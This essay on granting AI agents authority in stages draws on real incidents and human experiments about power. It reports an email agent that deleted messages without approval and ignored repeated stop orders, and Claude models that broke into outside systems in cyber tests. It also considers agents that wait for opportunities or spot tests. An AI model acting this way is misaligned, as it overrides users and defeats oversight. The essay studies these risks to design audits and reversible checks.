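In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, started using an AI agent on her real email. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had been trying it out for weeks in a test inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a person's computer. Yue told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved.

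That had worked well in the test inbox, but in the real one the agent started deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She wasn't sure this fully explained what happened. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had previously deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed something.

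If Yue's explanation is right, the agent's disposition d(a | x) may not have changed, because after compaction the agent's situation x no longer included the order to wait. Yue hadn't varied inbox size, an effect modifier, in her trial. She could have done so safely by filling the test inbox with copies of her real emails, so this gap in overlap was avoidable. Her explanation doesn't explain as easily why the agent ignored her later messages.

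This is one person's account, and it doesn't include how many times the agent had behaved well. But it is a useful warning against looking only for bad motives. After gaining access, the agent did something it hadn't done in weeks of testing, and it needed no hidden goal to do so.

Developers sometimes give an agent more access than they realize. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models.

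The source setting was therefore more dangerous than the testers believed. But the models had been told that they couldn't reach anything outside the test, so the incidents are limited evidence about their dispositions and can't alone establish what the same models would have done with accurate instructions.

Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, where the fourth turned up later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. To calculate how often models do this when they can, we would need to know how many times a model could have reached an outside system. We can't use the total number of transcripts instead, because most showed no sign of internet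 access and so contained no opportunity.

Many ordinary users have deliberately widened an agent's permissions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for new users.

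This doesn't mean the agent behaved worse with more freedom, because users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it. The experienced group also includes only people who kept using the product, so it may leave out those who had the worst experiences. These records show how users extend trust. Finding out whether the agent deserved that trust would require an audit of its actions.

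An agent that works longer without a check can also fail more often, even if each step is as reliable as before. The longest Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by Goldman, warned that a system with 95 percent accuracy on individual steps becomes "chaotic" over 20 of them. If errors are independent, such a system has a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error (0.95¹⁰) and a 36 percent chance of completing twenty (0.95²⁰).

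### Granting authority in stages

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best example in favor of expanding authority gradually. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) recounts that the company began with safety drivers in limited areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. It used the data from each stage to train better models for more difficult conditions. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

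The purchasing company could do something similar by raising the agent's limit tenfold at a time, from €500 to €5,000 and so on. It would reach €50 million in five steps. If the violation rate starts at r₀ and no step raises it by more than d, then after k steps it is at most

r₀ + kd

With r₀ = 0.1 percent and d = 0.5 percentage points, the rate after five steps is at most 2.6 percent.

Smaller steps don't necessarily improve this bound. Doubling the limit each time takes 17 steps, and with the same d, the bound becomes 8.6 percent. If d shrinks in proportion to the size of the step on this scale, which is the smoothness assumption again, the bound stays at about 2.6 percent however finely the company divides the increase, because the total distance is the same.

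The benefit comes from measuring between steps. After auditing a sample at one limit, the company can replace the accumulated bound with a fresh upper bound on the current rate, then add d for the next step only. If all n audited orders are clean, the forecast for the next step is at most about 3/n + d. Suppose the company will continue only if this is no more than 5 percent:

| Largest possible rise in the next step (d) | Clean orders needed before taking it |
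|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 75 |
| 2 points | 100 |
| 4 points | 300 |
| 4.9 points | 3,000 |
| 5 points or more | No number is enough |

More auditing can't make up for a large or unknown d, and the company can't measure d in advance because it describes a change that hasn't happened yet. The fifth rise could be large even if the first four were small. If all five steps were alike, so that the largest rise was equally likely to come at any of them, the last step would have a one in five chance of bringing a rise bigger than any before it. The steps usually aren't alike, since people tend to leave the most dangerous powers until last.

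Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk from AI confidently, even over a few months. Setting d for a new, more capable model is a version of that problem. Setting d for a higher spending limit with the same weights should be easier, at least if the agent isn't waiting for a particular opportunity. If it is waiting, the rise could be zero at every step until the last.

The last step may also be irreversible. Waymo can withdraw the fleet if a car performs badly in a new district, although someone may already have been hurt. But if the agent has lasting control of the accounts, the company may be unable to regain control.

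The company can sometimes redesign the last step to be reversible. For example, the bank could hold every large payment for 48 hours, during which an auditor could cancel it. The agent would still handle €50 million, but the company wouldn't need to know how it behaves when nobody can undo its decisions. The hold has to be outside the agent's control, and it won't help if the auditors can't recognize a bad payment.

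### How well small experiments predict what people do

Economists have long used games with small sums of money to study generosity and trust. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) tested whether behavior in these games predicts how the same people act elsewhere.

Their 2015 working paper describes the design. Participants came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games, most about dividing or sharing £10, with real payment for one game chosen at random. On the third, they did an unrelated task. As they left, they encountered one of five situations the researchers had arranged, in which they could give money or help someone.

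The games did not significantly explain what people did on the way out or what they said they had done in the past. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled earlier studies and found that only 39.7 percent of the reported correlations between laboratory and field behavior were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. Even that average may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

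If both kinds of behavior follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.14 means that someone who is more generous than average in the laboratory has about a 54 percent chance of being more generous than average in the field, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

The correlation of 0.14 may understate the real relationship, because a single decision is a noisy measure of character and noise lowers correlations. If half the variation in each measure were noise, the correlation between the underlying traits would be 0.14/0.5 = 0.28, which is still weak. The games also deliberately remove most of the context, so they may be a worse guide than a realistic trial of the job.

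Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list six reasons that the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave for expecting people to behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. People in a laboratory know that someone is watching, and they are seldom anonymous. The context, the stakes and the people themselves differ from those outside, and the experiment restricts both their options and how far ahead they need to look. At least the scrutiny, the stakes and the options would change for the purchasing agent.

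### What power and larger stakes do to people

Larger stakes alone seem to change people's behavior less than one might fear. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined the results of earlier experiments. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, the share that people offered hardly changed as the sum grew. In the dictator game, people gave away a slightly smaller share of larger sums.

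The difference between the two games suggests that a larger prize may tempt people mainly when nobody can block their decision. This gives the company a reason to test the larger budget and the missing accountant together as well as separately, since their combined effect may be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied how much power leaders had. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and could choose options that increased their own earnings while reducing the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to abuse their position when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, which followed 240 participants over time, people who scored higher on honesty abused their position less at first,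 but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

That last result is a problem for anyone relying on a clean early record, because the honesty measure predicted how leaders would behave at first but not how power would change them.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students, measuring each person's *moral identity*, or how central being moral was to their self-image. Some students wrote about a time when they had power, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved their chance of winning $100, but the prize would be lost if the group took too many.

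| What the student wrote about | Weaker moral identity | Stronger moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | About 6.5 points | About 6.5 points |
| Having power | About 7.5 points | About 5.5 points |

With equal numbers of each kind of student, the average would be 6.5 points in both rows. A researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded that power made no difference, when it had made some people greedier and others more restrained. The students who had written about an ordinary day behaved alike, so their choices did not predict who would respond to power in which way, although a separate measurement of moral identity did.

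I put little weight on the exact numbers, because each cell of the table contains only about 25 students and writing about power makes people feel powerful without giving them more options. Leaders in the study by Bendahan and colleagues did gain options, so that study is closer to the company's proposal. The two studies also measured different traits, so they don't directly contradict each other about whether good character protects people. Both rely on laboratory games, however, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez give reason to doubt that such games predict what people do in real positions of power.

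### People and AI systems as subjects

An employer who trusts a new treasurer relies on incentives and on long experience with people in general, as Carlsmith does with his friend Bob. The AI purchasing agent has few predecessors, and training may have given them quite different dispositions from its own. The prospect of a career or a good reputation may also have no effect on its behavior. Developers replace models overnight with more capable versions that keep the same name and job, which an employer can't do with a treasurer's mind.

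The findings about people don't transfer directly to language models. Testosterone has no role in a model, and nobody knows whether a model has anything that works like moral identity. A model trained on human writing might imitate how people in power behave, but it might equally imitate how others say they should.

AI systems have large advantages over people as experimental subjects. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could show each participant only one situation on the way out, because a second would have made people suspicious. The company can save an exact copy of its agent and present it with the same order a thousand times at €500 and a thousand times at €5 million, and the agent will have no memory of earlier trials. This removes most of the noise that weakens the human correlations. Because the company doesn't have to compare different individuals, any difference beyond chance must come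 from what it changed. The company can also copy the agent before a real promotion and later compare the copy with the agent that has months of experience. Repetition doesn't help, though, if the agent recognizes the trials as tests.

Copies are also less independent than people. Suppose a firm hires 100 managers, each with a 2 percent chance of being corrupt. If their characters are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is corrupt, but nearly all the others will be honest and may catch the offender. If the firm instead deploys 100 copies of an agent with a 2 percent chance of being corrupt, the copies share the same disposition, so there is a 98 percent chance that none are corrupt and a 2 percent chance that all are. The expected number of corrupt managers is two in both cases, but if the copies are corrupt, no honest copy is left to notice. A required second signature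 on large orders therefore shouldn't come from another copy of the same model.
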